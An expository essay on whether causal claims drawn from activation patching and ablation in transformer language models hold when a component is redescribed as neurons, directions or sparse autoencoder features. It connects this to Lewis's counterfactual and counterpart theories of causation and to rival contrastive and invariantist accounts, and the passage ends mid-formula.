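# Whether causal claims from activation patching and ablation survive a change in how the component is described

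## How interventions on a network support causal claims, and what a description adds

Activation patching and ablation are experimental methods for finding which parts of a neural network are responsible for a behavior. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behavior from the computations inside it. In both methods, a researcher runs the network, overwrites some of the numbers it has computed partway through, lets the computation finish, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the researcher usually concludes that the overwritten part was a cause of the behavior.

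That conclusion depends on how researchers choose to divide the network into parts. They can describe the same numbers as individual neurons, as a mixture of directions, or as a set of learned features with names such as "French landmark". All of these descriptions are in use, sometimes for the same network and behavior, and a causal claim that holds under one may fail under another.

### Inside a transformer

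Most of these experiments use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel to carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, each with its own output. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Attention and the MLP both add their output to the vector at each position, and this running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

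An activation is any vector the network computes between its input and its output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" broadly, to mean a single entry of such a vector. A site is the place where a researcher intervenes, such as the residual stream after layer 20 at the word "Tower".

### One patching run

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, describe a browser tool for running such experiments without programming, and they explain patching with two prompts. The source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", leads the network to output "Paris". The target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", leads it to output "Rome". The experiment takes three forward passes, a forward pass being one complete run from input to output:

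1. Run the source prompt and save the activation at the chosen site.
2. Run the target prompt undisturbed and record the output.
3. Run the target prompt again, but overwrite the activation at the corresponding site with the saved one, and let the later layers carry on from there.

If the output of the third pass moves toward "Paris", the saved activation was enough to cause some of the Eiffel Tower behavior in the Colosseum prompt. In one demonstration, Lincroft and colleagues convert the layer-20 activation at "Tower" directly into vocabulary scores, where "France" ranks first and "Paris" third. When they patch the same activation into the Colosseum prompt, the network outputs "Paris", so the direct readout poorly predicted how later layers would use the activation.

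To put a number on the change, the researcher needs an output measure. A common one is the logit difference, in this case the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it is 5 for the Eiffel Tower prompt, −4 for the undisturbed Colosseum prompt and 2 for the patched run. The effect of the patch is then 2 − (−4) = 6. Many papers rescale, as *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does, so that 0 stands for the unpatched run and 1 for full recovery of the source behavior. On that scale the patch scores 6/9, or about 0.67. In general, for an output measure m, an input x and a replacement value a′:

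effect = m(x, with a′ at the site) − m(x, undisturbed)

Mueller and colleagues call this quantity the indirect effect because it measures influence that passes through the site. They subtract in the opposite order, which only reverses the sign.

The choice of measure can affect the conclusion. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference because each part of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, and the logit difference grows roughly in proportion to what a part adds. Probability does not grow in proportion, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that simply damages the network pushes all logits toward equality. In the invented example, that would move the difference from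 −4 to 0, which looks like 44 percent recovery although the network has recovered nothing.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares the effects of patching MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject's name and at the middle tokens of the name, using factual prompts. With random noise as the corruption, the last token had 1.74 times the total effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference. Changing the output measure reversed the ranking of the two positions, even though the interventions were the same. Any test of whether a causal claim survives a new description therefore has to keep the output measure fixed.

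### What the second prompt controls

An activation contains much more than the fact of interest, and the prompt pair determines which of its contents the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this by varying the Colosseum prompt. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates where the network tracks the language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it processes the landmark, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates where it selects the attribute. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) likewise notes that in experiments on multiple-choice questions, the altered prompt essentially defines the task.

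The direction of a patch also affects what it tests. Researchers call the prompt that produces the behavior of interest "clean" and the altered one "corrupted". Denoising patches clean values into a corrupted run to test whether the patched activation is sufficient to restore the behavior. The Eiffel Tower patch above is an example. Noising patches corrupted values into a clean run to test whether the original activation is necessary for the behavior.

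These tests can give different results. Suppose a network produces a behavior only when two components, A and B, both have their clean values. Denoising A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, while noising A alone breaks the behavior. If either component is enough, denoising A restores the behavior, and noising A leaves it intact because B is still clean. A researcher who asks whether A matters can therefore get opposite answers from the two tests on the same network, even when the description of A stays the same.

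### Ablation

Ablation does not need a carefully matched second prompt. The researcher overwrites an activation with a value meant to remove its contribution. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the average over many inputs, and resampling ablation uses the value from one randomly chosen input, though Heimersheim and Nanda also apply "resample ablation" to noising with a chosen prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for studying reward models, suggests zero ablation when no contrasting pair is available, but warns that zeros can put the network in a state unlike any it normally reaches.

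An ablation removes everything at the site, so it can find parts that matter but reveals little about how they matter. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, ablating a neuron that detects the word "dog" may weaken the network's preference for "is" over "are" after a singular subject, even though the neuron has no general role in grammatical agreement. Patching activations from "The keys" into "The key" would pick out little besides parts sensitive to grammatical number.

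Setting an ordinary neuron to zero can also be an arbitrary way to remove it, because its usual value may be far from zero. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, allows an exception for units whose default value is zero, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. The same procedure can therefore be a reasonable way to remove a feature.

### One activation, several descriptions

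A description divides the activation at a site into named parts or values. Real activations have thousands of entries, but a two-entry activation such as (4, 2) is enough to show the idea.

The activation (4, 2) can be described in several ways. In terms of neurons, the first is at 4 and the second is at 2. In terms of the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), the activation is 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1). With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), it might be 4 × (1, 0.4) plus a leftover of (0, 0.4) that the SAE doesn't capture, with the SAE's other features at zero. A feature here is one named part of the activation under a given description, usually a direction together with a strength.

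The SAE needs more explanation. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A popular hypothesis holds that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, each as its own direction, which is workable if only a few concepts are active at once. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) expresses this as a model in which the activation is a sum of a few directions plus noise. An SAE is a small separate network that researchers train to recover such a sum. It has an encoder, which computes feature strengths f from an activation x, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

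f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

x = x̂ + e

W, V, b and c are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of V are the feature directions, and there are typically many more of them than entries in the activation. Training penalizes both the error e and the use of many features at once, but it doesn't take into account what the network does with the activation afterwards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the training data, no method of this kind can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

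It is an open question which description suits language models best. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire goes further in an essay that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, taken separately) have one main function.

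Several descriptions can also be useful for a single computation. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" At layer 18, at the last token, the network computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues describe the work at that layer as the activity of 28 MLP neurons, about 0.2 percent of the neurons there. They describe its result in the residual stream by pairs of directions in which the sum moves around a circle, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. They also use a trained subspace, a block of up to eight dimensions for the months task, which they patch as a unit:

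h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

Here h_o is the original activation, h_c is the activation from the other prompt, and R is the matrix whose columns span the subspace. The formula replaces the coordinates of h_o inside the subspace with those of h_c and leaves the rest of h_o unchanged.

### Four kinds of redescription

Redescription replaces one description of a site with another while the network, the inputs and the actual activation stay the same. Its effect on a causal claim can vary considerably depending on what changes.

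The mildest case is relabelling the same part. A researcher might call a feature "Paris" and later, after looking at more text, "French landmarks". Every intervention on the feature still has the same result, but the claim about the feature's content can change. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that a verbal label for a feature normally rests on how well it predicts when the feature is active, and that this does not confirm the feature's causal role.

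A change of coordinates describes the same activity using different parts, but loses no information. The neuron values (4, 2) and the direction strengths (3, 1) determine each other exactly, so every intervention in one description has a translation into the other. However, an intervention on one part in one description can change two parts in the other. Setting the strength of (1, 1) to zero leaves neuron values of (1, −1), which lowers both neurons by 3. Setting the first neuron to zero leaves (0, 2), which changes both direction strengths.

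Changing the grain of a description merges or splits components. Feucht and colleagues sort their 28 neurons into clusters, one for each period, but could equally treat all 28 as one component. Merging too many parts can make a causal claim uninformative. Mueller and colleagues observe that all information has to pass through a full layer, so replacing a layer's whole output with its output from another input makes the rest of the network behave exactly as if it had received that input. Every layer therefore transmits the behavior. Splitting allows more specific claims, but also raises the question of how to divide an effect among parts that work only together.

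An approximate re-encoding omits part of the activation. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes the true residual stream as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error, which can be substantial. For SAEs with 8,192 features trained on activations from Google's Gemma 3 4B, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports a residual of 0.28 at a sparsity setting of 32 and 0.22 at 128. A researcher who intervenes on a feature must decide whether to keep the error. In the small example, removing the only active feature leaves (0, 0.4) if the error stays in place and (0, 0) if it does not. Moving from neurons to SAE features usually combines all three substantive changes: new directions, a different number of parts, and an error.

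### Measured effects and attributions

An intervention replaces one complete vector at a site with another, however the researcher describes it. The network, the input, the two vectors and the output measure together determine the size of the effect. A researcher who describes the site in terms of neurons and one who describes it in terms of directions must therefore agree on how the logit difference changed when (1, −1) replaced (4, 2).

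To attribute a behavior to a named component, researchers need more than the measured effect of replacing an activation. They also need an account of what the activation would have been if that component had been absent or different, because on the usual counterfactual view, a cause is something without which the effect would not have occurred. This account depends on how the component is described. Removing the first neuron's contribution from the activation (4, 2) gives (0, 2), while removing the (1, 1) direction gives (1, −1). The measured effects of these replacements can differ without conflicting, so any conflict is between the attributions that researchers base on them.

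If the network, the inputs and the output measure stay fixed and only the description of a site changes, which causal claims keep their truth value, and which effect sizes stay the same?

Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction in their example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If overwriting an activation changes how often the model refuses, that supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not the claim that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism.

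*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) used optimization to search an MLP layer for a direction that would change which fact a language model stated. Patching along that direction very often worked. Replacing the whole layer's activation did not, and neither did patching only the part of the direction that later computation uses. The rest of the direction, which later computation ignores, resembled the difference between the two subjects. The patch apparently gave influence to a difference that normally has none. The effect is real, but it is weak evidence that the model normally uses that direction to recall the fact.

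## How counterpart choice changes the truth of a causal claim

A researcher who says that a component caused a behavior needs some view of what would count as that component being absent. Philosophers have the same problem with ordinary events. Imagine that a man greets a friend too loudly and the friend replies, but would also have replied to a soft greeting. Whether the loud greeting caused the reply depends on whether greeting the friend softly counts as the loud greeting being absent.

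The literature on this problem deals with greetings, thefts and tennis serves rather than neural networks. It combines the philosopher David Lewis's theory of causation with his theory of what it means to say that a thing could have been different.

### Causation as dependence between events

Lewis published his theory of causation in 1973, and Lewis (1986), in *Events*, restates it. An event e depends causally on a distinct event c if e would not have occurred without c. One event causes another if the second depends on the first, either directly or through a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. Philosophers write the dependence as

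¬O(c) □→ ¬O(e)

where O(c) means that c occurs, ¬ means "not", and □→ stands for "if it were the case that ..., it would be the case that ...".

To evaluate such a conditional, Lewis used possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. Some are closer to the actual world than others because they resemble it more in their facts and laws. In the simplified version that McDonnell (2015), in *Counterfactuals and Counterparts*, adopts, the conditional is true if e is missing from all of the closest worlds in which c does not occur. (The simplification is to assume that there are some closest worlds, rather than an endless series of closer and closer ones.)

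Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, illustrates the test with a barometer whose reading falls before a storm. The closest worlds in which the reading doesn't fall are exactly like ours until a few seconds beforehand, when a tiny violation of the laws of nature inside the barometer keeps the needle still. The storm still comes in those worlds, so the falling reading did not cause it. Lewis excluded "backtracking" reasoning, in which one infers from the still needle that the air pressure must have been high and there would have been no storm. Allowing it would count every reliable symptom as a cause.

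The definition also requires the events to be distinct. *Events* borrows an example in which someone writes "Larry" and, in doing so, writes "rr". Without the "rr" there would have been no "Larry", but Lewis did not count this dependence as causal, because it is the dependence of a whole on its part.

Hardly anyone now accepts the theory in this simple form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports that decades of discussion have cast doubt on any such simple analysis, and Lewis himself later abandoned his, largely because it gives the wrong answer when a backup would have produced the effect anyway. McDonnell (2015), in *Events and Their Counterparts*, grants this and uses the theory only as a working test. Its simplicity is useful here because it shows exactly where a description can make a difference. The test requires worlds in which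 c does not occur, but it leaves open what counts as c not occurring.

### One dishpan, two sets of counterparts

Lewis's second theory concerns claims about what a particular thing could have been. For example, the claim that the British politician George Osborne could have had eleven fingers means, in terms of possible worlds, that somebody in some world has eleven fingers. Kaiserman explains that Lewis denied this person is Osborne himself because Osborne has exactly ten fingers, and nobody can have both exactly ten and exactly eleven.

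Lewis concluded that each ordinary thing exists in only one world. Its counterparts are things in other worlds that resemble it in some respect. Osborne could have had eleven fingers if one of his counterparts has eleven fingers.

Things can resemble each other in many respects, so Osborne has many sets of counterparts. A claim about what he could have been may be true relative to one set and false relative to another. On Lewis's view, the conversational context determines which set is relevant, and that context includes the words the speaker uses to refer to him.

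Lewis used this to solve a puzzle about a plastic dishpan. A factory synthesizes the plastic in the mold, so the plastic and the dishpan begin to exist at the same moment, and an incinerator later destroys them together. Had the order for dishpans arrived a day later, the same plastic would have gone into a different mold and become a wastebasket. The factory would have made the dishpan the next day, out of other plastic. It seems, then, that the plastic could have been a wastebasket but the dishpan could not. If the two differ in what they could have been, they can't be the same thing.

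Lewis thought it absurd to count the plastic and the dishpan as two objects, and asked why, if there were two, they didn't weigh twice as much as one. He held that there is one object and two ways of representing it. The alternative world contains two candidates for its counterpart: the wastebasket, which consists of the same plastic, and the dishpan from the next day, which is also a dishpan. Calling the object "the plastic" tends to make the wastebasket its counterpart, while calling it "the dishpan" tends to make the later dishpan its counterpart. "The plastic could have been a wastebasket" is therefore true and "the dishpan could have been a wastebasket" false, even though both sentences are about the same object.

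### Counterparts for events

Lewis did not treat events this way and had a separate theory for them, but McDonnell extends the treatment to events. On this account, an event is a region of a world, and each region contains just one event. If Ava gives a loud, crowded birthday party, there is one party with several descriptions. Which events in other worlds are its counterparts depends partly on how a speaker represents it. To the neighbor, the party may be essentially loud and only accidentally Ava's, so a loud party given by somebody else would count as a counterpart. To the guests, it is essentially Ava's, and a quieter party of hers would still count. "Essential" here means only that all of the event's counterparts share the feature under that representation.

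McDonnell then puts counterparts into Lewis's test and calls the result CCT, for counterpart-theoretic and counterfactual theory. An event e causally depends on an event c under a counterpart relation R if and only if

¬O(cₙ) □→ ¬O(eₘ)

where n is the set of counterparts that R assigns to c, and m is the set that R assigns to e. In words: had no R-counterpart of c occurred, no R-counterpart of e would have occurred. Applying the test takes three steps:

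1. Use the description and the context to settle what all the counterparts of the cause have in common, and do the same for the effect.
2. Find the closest worlds that contain no counterpart of the cause.
3. Check those worlds for counterparts of the effect. If any of them contains one, the effect does not depend on the cause under this relation.

In the second step, the broader the cause's counterpart set, the more a world must differ from ours to contain none of its members. If the set is narrow, a small difference in manner or timing is enough for the event not to have occurred.

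### A loud greeting and a stolen bicycle

*Events* gives an example in which John says "Hello" to Fred, rather too loudly, and Fred greets him in return. John's saying "Hello" seems to have caused Fred's greeting, but his saying it loudly seems not to have, since Fred would have answered a softer greeting too.

Kaiserman works through the case with two counterpart relations. Under the first, the counterparts of what John did are all sayings of "Hello" by John, loud or quiet. In the closest worlds without any of these, John says nothing and Fred does not greet him, so the causal claim is true. Under the second relation, only loud sayings of "Hello" are counterparts. In the closest worlds without one of those, John says "Hello" more softly and Fred still greets him, so the causal claim is false. John's utterance and Fred's habits are the same in both cases. The only difference is how much the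 utterance must change before it counts as not having occurred.

Adding an adverb is only one way to change the counterparts. In an example that McDonnell takes from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, the words stay the same and only the stress moves. Susan has her eye on a bicycle and a pair of skis in the same shop. One night she breaks in and steals the bicycle, and the police arrest her. Compare:

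- Susan's *stealing* the bicycle caused her arrest.
- Susan's stealing the *bicycle* caused her arrest.

The claim that Susan's *stealing* the bicycle caused her arrest sounds true, while the claim that her stealing the *bicycle* caused it sounds false. McDonnell takes the stress to indicate what is essential to the event. With the stress on "stealing", every counterpart is a theft, of a bicycle or anything else. In the closest worlds without a theft, Susan takes nothing and nobody arrests her. With the stress on "bicycle", every counterpart involves a bicycle, though Susan might be riding it rather than stealing it. In at least some of the closest worlds without such an event, she steals skis instead, and the police arrest her for that.

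The example depends on Susan also wanting the skis. If the bicycle had been the only thing in the shop that she wanted, she would plausibly have stayed at home in the closest worlds without a bicycle event. Both claims would then be true. The stress indicates which worlds to examine, and what happens in those worlds depends on Susan, the shop and the police. McDonnell also warns against treating stress as a rule, because in more complicated cases it is only one clue to what a speaker regards as essential.

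### The description of the effect

Both of these examples vary the description of the cause. A third, which McDonnell takes from Michael McDermott, varies the description of the effect instead. The tennis player John McEnroe is tense, and he serves awkwardly. "McEnroe's tension caused him to serve awkwardly" seems acceptable, but "McEnroe's tension caused him to serve" does not, although there was only one serve.

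The closest worlds without the tension are the same for both claims: McEnroe is relaxed, throws the ball up, arches his back and serves well. If every counterpart of the actual serve has to be awkward, these worlds contain no counterpart of it, and the serve depends on the tension. If any serve by McEnroe at that moment is a counterpart, some of these worlds contain one, and the serve doesn't depend on the tension.

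Lewis noticed the same thing about John's greeting. John's tension was among the causes of his saying "Hello" loudly, but not of his saying "Hello".

The effect in a causal claim can be defined too narrowly or too broadly. *Events* gives the example of a doctor who keeps a patient alive until 4:12, when the patient would otherwise have died at 4:08. If the exact time is essential to the death, that death would not have occurred without the doctor's efforts, so the doctor caused it. Lewis rejected this conclusion. He also rejected the opposite extreme, where any death of the patient, at any time and from any cause, counts as the same event. On that standard, someone could cause the patient's death only if the patient would otherwise have lived forever. Our ordinary claims about what killed someone rely on a standard between these extremes, which speakers rarely spell out.

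### Two choices for every causal claim

Kaiserman shows how the relativity of causal claims to counterpart choice follows from Lewis's own commitments. Suppose that each event, like each ordinary object, exists in only one world. If "c does not occur" meant that c itself is missing from a world, it would be true at every non-actual world, and so would "e does not occur". Every event would then depend on every other. So "c does not occur" must mean that a world contains no counterpart of c, and likewise for e. But an event has different sets of counterparts under different counterpart relations, so a causal claim is true or false only relative to a choice of relation for the cause and another for the effect. McDonnell's single relation R settles both choices at once, because it assigns a set of counterparts to each event.

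To see how the choices interact, suppose we add to the story of John and Fred that Fred always matches the volume of the person greeting him, so his reply to John was loud.

| Counterparts of John's greeting | Counterparts of Fred's reply | Closest worlds without the cause | Does the reply depend on the greeting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any "Hello" from John | Any reply from Fred | John is silent, and Fred doesn't reply | Yes |
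| Any "Hello" from John | Only loud replies | John is silent, and Fred doesn't reply | Yes |
| Only loud "Hellos" | Any reply from Fred | John speaks softly, and Fred replies softly | No |
| Only loud "Hellos" | Only loud replies | John speaks softly, and Fred replies softly | Yes |

The last two rows describe the same worlds but have opposite answers, because a soft reply is a counterpart of Fred's actual reply in only one of the rows.

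The definition also makes cause and effect asymmetric. Narrowing the effect's set of counterparts can never destroy a dependence, because if the closest worlds without the cause contain no reply of any kind, they contain no loud reply either. But narrowing can create a dependence, as happens from the third row to the fourth and with the word "awkwardly" in the McEnroe example.

Narrowing the cause's set of counterparts can create or destroy a dependence, because it changes which worlds the test examines. It destroys one between the first row and the third. To see how it can create one, suppose that John's loud "Hello" woke a neighbor, and that he would have rung a loud bell if he had not spoken. In the closest worlds without any "Hello", he rings the bell and the neighbor wakes up. In the closest worlds without a loud "Hello", he says it softly and the neighbor sleeps on. The waking therefore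 depends on the greeting if only loud greetings are counterparts, but not if any greeting is. A true claim of dependence thus survives any narrowing of its effect if the cause's counterparts stay the same, but it may not survive a more specific description of the cause.

McDonnell has since argued on other grounds for treating causes and effects differently. *The Non-occurrence of Events* (2016) examines what it takes for an event not to occur, and concludes that a simple counterfactual analysis needs one standard for causes and another for effects.

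Kaiserman argues that, given a counterfactual account of causation, if claims about what could have been are relative to counterpart relations, then causal claims are too. Kaiserman does not claim that causation is in fact relative in this way. The paper assigns the resulting view to "Shlewis", an imaginary counterpart of Lewis, and argues that it is better motivated, by Lewis's own standards, than Lewis's actual view. A reader who rejects counterpart theory or the counterfactual account can accept the argument without changing their beliefs about causes.

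### Does causation then depend on our words?

On the counterpart view, replacing "his serve" with "his awkward serve" can turn a true causal claim into a false one, even though both phrases name the same event. Most people, though, think that whether one event caused another doesn't depend on how anyone describes them. In the thesis, McDonnell quotes the philosopher Peter Menzies as saying that if causation is a natural relation between events, it should hold however we describe them, so such a replacement should never make a true causal claim false.

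McDonnell replies that the problem comes from the evidence and would arise even without counterpart theory. People accept that tension caused the awkward serve but deny that it caused the serve. Anyone who takes those judgments seriously has to say either that the causal facts shift with the context, or that there is a gap between the causal facts and whatever makes our causal claims true. McDonnell stays neutral between the two.

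The thesis takes the second option. It proposes counterfactual truth conditions for causal talk, which vary with context, and a separate counterfactual standard for causation itself, which is mind-independent. Menzies had already objected to strategies of this sort because it would be surprising if our thinking about causes used the same idea of difference-making in two separate roles. McDonnell accepts that this needs explaining and tries to explain it.

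Even without the second standard, much in these examples depends on facts the speaker doesn't choose. A speaker who says "loudly" may select one set of counterparts over another, but this doesn't affect whether Fred answers soft greetings. Two people who agree on the counterparts can still disagree about Fred, or about which worlds are closest, and one of them can be wrong.

The worry would be more serious if speakers could choose any set they liked. Kaiserman tests this with the claim that someone's nose-scratching last year caused their promotion today. Suppose the person had also been thinking of moving to Bermuda, which would have ended any chance of promotion. We could build an artificial set containing the nose-scratching and everything else the person might have done that was compatible with the promotion. In the closest worlds where they do nothing from that set, they might move to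 Bermuda and not be promoted, so the promotion would count as depending on the scratching.

Kaiserman answers that such a set would almost certainly not be a set of counterparts. Counterparts have to resemble one another, and the members of this set have nothing in common except that they suit the argument. The nose-scratching claim is then false on every reading, which seems right. This answer relies on a distinction between natural and contrived resemblance, which Kaiserman assumes rather than defends. The distinction is easy to apply to noses and Bermuda, but it would be harder to apply where people have no settled sense of which things are alike.

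### Objections to event counterparts

Other theories can give the same results. On one alternative, the serve and the awkward serve are two different events, and McEnroe's tension caused only the awkward serve. McDonnell concedes that this works and that it adds only more events to the world, not a new kind of thing. But it requires denying that McEnroe's awkward serve was the same event as his serve, or that the loud party was the same event as Ava's party. This is a real but modest drawback, and McDonnell does not claim to have refuted the alternative.

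Others would instead give up the counterpart view of events. Tang (2021), in *We Should Not Be a Counterpart Theorist of Events*, concludes that anyone who wants to stay at all faithful to the counterfactual analysis of causation should not adopt it. If Tang is right, the view fails at its main purpose, since philosophers proposed it chiefly to solve puzzles within that analysis. Merricks (2003), in *The End of Counterpart Theory*, rejects every version of counterpart theory, including Lewis's original version for objects.

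Kaiserman raises two more specific difficulties, both about language. The first, from the philosopher Kit Fine, is that changing the description can change the truth of a sentence that has nothing to do with causes or possibilities. The dishpan may be well made when the lump of plastic is not. It may have been rude of John to say "Hello" loudly but not rude of him to say "Hello". Counterparts in other worlds don't help explain these differences. If some other explanation covers them, it might cover the causal cases as well, and counterparts would then be unnecessary.

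The second difficulty, from John Hawthorne, concerns words whose meaning depends on context, such as "tall". If your best friend is the new power forward for the Denver Nuggets, and is tall for a person but not for a basketball player, you can't properly say that the new power forward is not tall but your best friend is, because a single use of "tall" doesn't normally switch standards mid-sentence. Yet it sounds fine to say that what caused Fred's reply was John's saying "Hello", not his saying it loudly. On the counterpart view, the single word "caused" in that sentence has to involve two counterpart relations at once. The same problem arises for the dishpan, since "the plastic, but not the dishpan, could have been a wastebasket" also sounds fine.

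These two objections count against a particular account of how causal sentences get their meaning, and against the insistence that there is a single event with several descriptions. They don't undermine the judgments about the cases, so someone who gives up event counterparts still has to explain why McEnroe's tension caused the awkward serve but did not cause the serve.

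## Rival explanations of why descriptions matter

Philosophers who don't use event counterparts explain these judgments in other ways. The two descriptions may name different events, or causal claims may contain unspoken contrasts. One of the two claims may be false and only sound right, or causation may be relative to a model of the situation. John's loud "Hello" is a convenient test for these proposals because nobody disputes that Fred would have answered a softer greeting but would have said nothing if John had kept quiet.

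### Two greetings at once

Lewis's own explanation was that two events occurred in the same place and at the same time when John spoke. In *Events*, he identifies an event with a class of spacetime regions, at most one from each possible world. Roughly, one event consists of regions where John says "Hello" at any volume, and the other consists only of regions where he says it loudly. Only the first event caused Fred's reply.

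Lewis then had to keep his theory from implying that one of these events causes the other. John could not have said "Hello" loudly without saying it, so the loud event depends on the plain one, and a simple counterfactual test would count the plain one as a cause of the loud one. Lewis thought this was clearly false. He replied that the two events, like a person and that person's nose, are neither identical nor distinct. He required cause and effect to be distinct, so the plain event does not count as a cause of the loud one.

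A new description does not automatically name a new event, though. Lewis noted that both of our phrases might name the plain event, with "loudly" mentioning something accidental about it. He accepted the second event because of the causal difference. He also limited how specific an event can be. An event whose essence included everything in a region would imply every other event there. None of them would then be distinct, so none could cause another, yet an electron's presence in a field does cause its acceleration in that same region.

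The philosopher Jaegwon Kim also counts more events than common sense does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he takes events to be instantiations of properties. Strolling and strolling leisurely are different properties, and Kaiserman quotes Kim as treating a man's stroll and his leisurely stroll as different events, "if not entirely distinct".

An obvious objection is that this counts one greeting twice. Lewis long found the objection persuasive, but he eventually answered that we can list both molecules and atoms without double counting, because molecules are not distinct from their atoms. Kaiserman finds this answer hard to reconcile with Lewis's treatment of the plastic dishpan. If it is absurd to posit two objects that don't weigh twice as much as one, it should be equally absurd to posit two greetings that aren't twice as loud as one. Lewis needs a further reason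 to accept two greetings but not two dishpans, since the reply about atoms does not obviously support treating them differently.

Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, raise a more practical problem. McEnroe's awkward serve disappoints the crowd, and a graceful serve would not have, so a believer in fine-grained events may say that the awkward serve was the cause and the serve was not. By the same reasoning, if a very awkward serve would have amused the crowd, the cause must be the moderately awkward serve, and if a right-handed one would have puzzled them, it must be the moderately awkward left-handed serve. Most ordinary causal claims would then be false, because speakers rarely know which details mattered. This objection assumes that a cause must be specific enough to guarantee its effect. Lewis's test does not require this. The plain serve passes the test because,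 if McEnroe had not served, the crowd would not have been disappointed by his serve.

### Claims with unspoken contrasts

Schaffer (2013), in *Causal Contextualism*, keeps a single greeting and adds two places to the causal relation. On this view, "c causes e" is short for

c rather than c* causes e rather than e*

where c* and e* are alternatives that did not happen. The longer claim is true, roughly, if and only if

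c* □→ e*

In words: if c* had occurred, e* would have occurred. The conversation supplies any alternatives that the speaker leaves out.

Kaiserman applies this to John. John's saying "Hello" loudly rather than saying nothing caused Fred to reply rather than not reply, because Fred would not have replied to silence. But John's saying it loudly rather than quietly did not cause the reply, because Fred would also have replied to a quiet "Hello". The word "loudly" makes us think of the quiet alternative, so the claim that John's saying "Hello" loudly caused Fred to reply sounds false.

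In this test, the contrast specifies what happens in place of the cause, so there is no need to search for the closest worlds in which the cause fails to occur, as Lewis's test requires. Schaffer argues that causation needs this structure to guide action. Manipulating a cause always means changing it to some particular other state, and the result may depend on which one.

The contrast for the effect matters as well. In another of Schaffer's examples, a railway switch has three settings. "Local" sends a train slowly to the station, "express" sends it there quickly, and "broken" derails it. Someone sets the switch to "local", and the passengers arrive slowly. Whether the setting caused this depends on both contrasts:

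| "Local" rather than | Slow arrival rather than fast arrival | Slow arrival rather than derailment |
|---|---|---|
| "Express" | True | False |
| "Broken" | False | True |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* also lists versions with a contrast for only the cause or only the effect, but neither could separate all four cells. In the 2005 formulation that Weber and De Bal quote, Schaffer uses sets of alternatives instead of single ones. Northcott (2008) concludes in *Causation and contrast classes* that causation is then well defined only if all of the cause's alternatives, or none of them, are suitably related to the effect's. For example, silence and a soft "Hello" lead to different results, so if the alternatives to John's loud "Hello" include both, the question of whether he caused the reply has no answer.

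Kaiserman prefers counterparts partly because people who already accept counterpart theory and a counterfactual account of causation can explain the data without adding contrasts. Kaiserman also objects that contrasts are too permissive. If the contrast is moving to Bermuda, the contrastive account implies that the nose-scratching caused the promotion. The counterpart account avoids this result through a resemblance requirement that contrasts don't have to meet. The claim sounds just as absurd from someone who nearly moved to Bermuda and is relieved to have stayed, which counts against the reply that nobody has Bermuda in mind.

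Schaffer concedes Kaiserman's remaining reason. Linguists usually derive contrasts from the question under discussion, but a causal claim needs two sources of contrasts. Suppose a king eats soup and dies, and his courtiers wonder whether the two events are connected. They take both events for granted, so their question provides no alternative to either. Schaffer suggests that causal claims might always raise the double question "What happened, and why?", but admits having no independent evidence for this. The counterpart account also needs two choices, but the two descriptions are at least a possible source for them.

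In *The Non-occurrence of Events*, McDonnell objects instead that almost any event becomes a cause of almost anything when contrasted with a drastic enough alternative, such as nuclear war, and that an obvious cause stops being one when contrasted with an alternative nearly identical to the event. Contrastivists accept these results because they regard "c caused e" as incomplete until someone specifies the alternatives. McDonnell answers that they still have to explain which alternatives are relevant, and have only moved that question from the meaning of causal claims to the conversation around them.

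### One answer in every context

Montminy and Russo deny that the conversation has any such role. They defend invariantism, the view that if the circumstances stay the same, a causal sentence has the same truth value whoever utters it. For distinct events c and e, "c causes e" is true, roughly, if and only if c and e both occur and

∃c* ∃e* (c* is a relevant alteration of c, c* □→ e*, and e* is significantly different from e)

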